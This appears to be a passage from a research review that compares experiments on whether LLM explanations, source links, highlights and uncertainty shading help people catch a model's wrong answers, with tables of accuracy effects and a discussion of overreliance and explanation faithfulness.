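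|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

The participants who got no help, or only passages, never saw GPT-3.5's verdict, so some of the harm may have come from the wrong verdict itself rather than from the explanation.

### Adding something to the same answer

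In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing everyone an answer. They gave 308 crowd workers factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Half of the answers shown were wrong. Each answer appeared either by itself or with a written explanation, three links to web sources, or both.

Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67 to 78 per cent when the model's answer was right and lowered it from 22 to 17 per cent when the answer was wrong. The drop is small enough to be chance, although the explanations' effects on right and wrong answers differed significantly. Links alone raised accuracy to 73 per cent on right answers and 32 per cent on wrong ones. With both links and an explanation, accuracy was 80 per cent on right answers and 23 per cent on wrong ones, so the explanation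 removed most of the links' benefit on wrong answers.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Accuracy was 30 per cent with contradictory explanations and 17 per cent with consistent ones. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may simply have been easier.

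Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a link. When the answer was wrong, participants' accuracy was 37 per cent if they clicked and 24 per cent if they didn't. Clicking may not explain the difference, because more careful people may also click more.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the key facts in a question and in the model's worked answer. Sixty-three students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without the highlights. Highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students' accuracy rose from 79 to 84 per cent when the model's answer was right, but fell from 72 to 55 per cent when it was wrong. Given the spread between students, the fall is probably not due to chance, but the rise could be.

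### Experiments from 2026

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 crowd workers check facts that a model had extracted from science news articles. The model had made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers, which made up 30 per cent of the answers participants saw. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only a model's written explanation of the answer.

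Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (86, 83 and 81 per cent), but the explanation group accepted far more answers. The reported acceptance rates imply that participants caught about 74 per cent of wrong answers with the whole article, 81 per cent with the paragraphs and only 40 per cent with the explanation. Since the explanation group couldn't see the article, these results are stronger evidence against replacing a source with an explanation than against offering both.

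Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1. There were 25 people per display, and half of the answers were wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% |
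| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 46% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones, but their own figures show that the summary did too. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, too few to rule out chance for any of the differences on wrong answers.

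Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested highlights on uncertain words in the output. They gave 192 people without medical jobs medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also follow links and search the web. Some saw the words of each answer shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probability. Their accuracy was 88 per cent when the model's answer was right and 42 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 53 per cent without shading.

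The shading significantly increased agreement with the model, but its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. In the paper's second set of estimates, the loss on wrong answers is about 6 points instead of 11.

None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026, and in all of them participants saw far more errors than a good model would make on easy questions. People who rarely see errors may check answers even less than these participants did.

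### Four displays compared

The table shows how each display changed accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for Irons and colleagues are again worked out from acceptance rates.

| Display | Study | Compared with | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Si and colleagues | Claim alone | +26 | −14 |
| Written rationale | Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | +11 | −5 |
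| Written rationale | Palod and colleagues | Answer alone | +14 | −4 |
| Written rationale | Irons and colleagues | Whole article | +7 | −33 |
| Highlighted input words | *HoT* | Same text, no highlights | +6 | −17 |
| Source passages | Si and colleagues | Claim alone | +18 | +5 |
| Source links | Kim and colleagues | Answer alone | +6 | +10 |
| Source passages | Irons and colleagues | Whole article | −7 | +7 |
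| Highlighted uncertain output words | Villavicencio and colleagues | Answer alone | +6 | −11 |

Showing sources is the only approach that never made people worse at catching errors, although some gains were small. Kim and colleagues used real, mostly accurate sources, and broken or irrelevant links would presumably help less.

A display that makes people worse at catching wrong answers can still raise their average accuracy. If it raises accuracy by $g$ points on right answers and lowers it by $l$ points on wrong ones, average accuracy rises when the share of right answers is above $l/(g+l)$. For the highlights in *HoT*, that threshold is $17/(6+17)$, or about 74 per cent. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the highlights would lead to about 54 more correct decisions on those answers. But people would also accept 17 more of the 100 wrong ones, so the highlights would be a poor choice for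 someone whose job is to find errors.

### Does cheaper checking explain the results?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it. On this view, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if checking it takes much less effort than solving the task again. Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets someone verify the answer.

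To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants it also drew a path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. In further experiments, people overrelied less when the explanation was easier to check and when correct answers earned more money.

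The results for source passages fit this account. In Irons and colleagues' study, people took 33 seconds per answer with the selected paragraphs, compared with 46 seconds with the whole article, and caught at least as many errors with the paragraphs. Contradictions fit too, because a reader can notice one without looking anything up. A written rationale often adds claims for the reader to check without providing anything to check them against.

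But the effort of checking can't explain why people did worse with some displays than with none. People could ignore a rationale that is too much trouble to check and do as well as they would without it. Something else must make them more willing to accept the answer. Si and colleagues' participants spent about as long per claim with passages and an explanation (2.7 minutes) as with passages alone (2.5 minutes). They caught fewer of GPT-3.5's errors with the explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had the evidence in front of them, so the explanation may have influenced how they read it.

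People can also rely on an uncertainty display instead of checking the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues showed another group an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning. These participants searched the web on 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty information, and their answers were no more accurate. Time saved is therefore poor evidence that a display makes checking easier, since people may simply be checking less.

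Highlights on uncertain words carry a similar risk. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores the uncertainty of individual phrases, warns that users may assume someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted. But an error the model is confident in gets almost no shading. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) says users need to know that such highlights show uncertainty about words, not meaning. For example, the word "Trains" at the start of the bridge answer might be dark red just because the sentence could have begun differently.

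### Confidence, trust and expertise

People's ratings are a poor guide to whether a display helps. When the answer was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 with the answer alone, 5.5 with an explanation and 5.4 with links. But their accuracy fell with explanations and rose with links. Irons and colleagues' explanation group trusted the AI more than the other groups, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3, although its answers were no better.

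These experiments provide little evidence about professionals. The participants were students or people recruited online, and several studies deliberately chose people who couldn't easily solve the task themselves. A doctor might notice a medical error that a layperson would miss, however the answer is presented. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators may be less inclined to accept a model's explanations, but they didn't test this.

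### Did anyone test the effect of faithfulness?

None of these studies showed that its explanations were faithful before giving them to people. Bansal and colleagues chose LIME with a particular model because human judges ranked that combination highest, which tests plausibility. Kim and colleagues did not assume that their explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and they took the links from a different system. Irons and colleagues chose passages by shared wording, without measuring whether those passages had influenced the answer.

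Villavicencio and colleagues' shading showed probabilities from the model that wrote the answer. But they did not settle how well those probabilities identified errors, so the shading may have failed because the probabilities were poor at identifying them. The maze experiments had no real model for an explanation to be faithful to.

Palod and colleagues' participants seem to have judged faithfulness badly. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57 per cent for the reasoning trace. R1 wrote the trace before answering, whereas a different model wrote the argument afterwards.

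None of the experiments directly varied how faithful the explanations were while measuring people's decisions. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues compared genuine explanations with unfaithful ones and found that people trusted both equally when they saw them separately. The study did not measure whether people caught more errors.

Researchers could test this directly with a case where they have confirmed, by editing the document, that the model copied "1928" from the building sentence. They would show one group an explanation naming that sentence and another group an explanation naming the trains sentence. The second explanation would be unfaithful, but it might well help more, because anyone who checked the trains sentence would find the right date.
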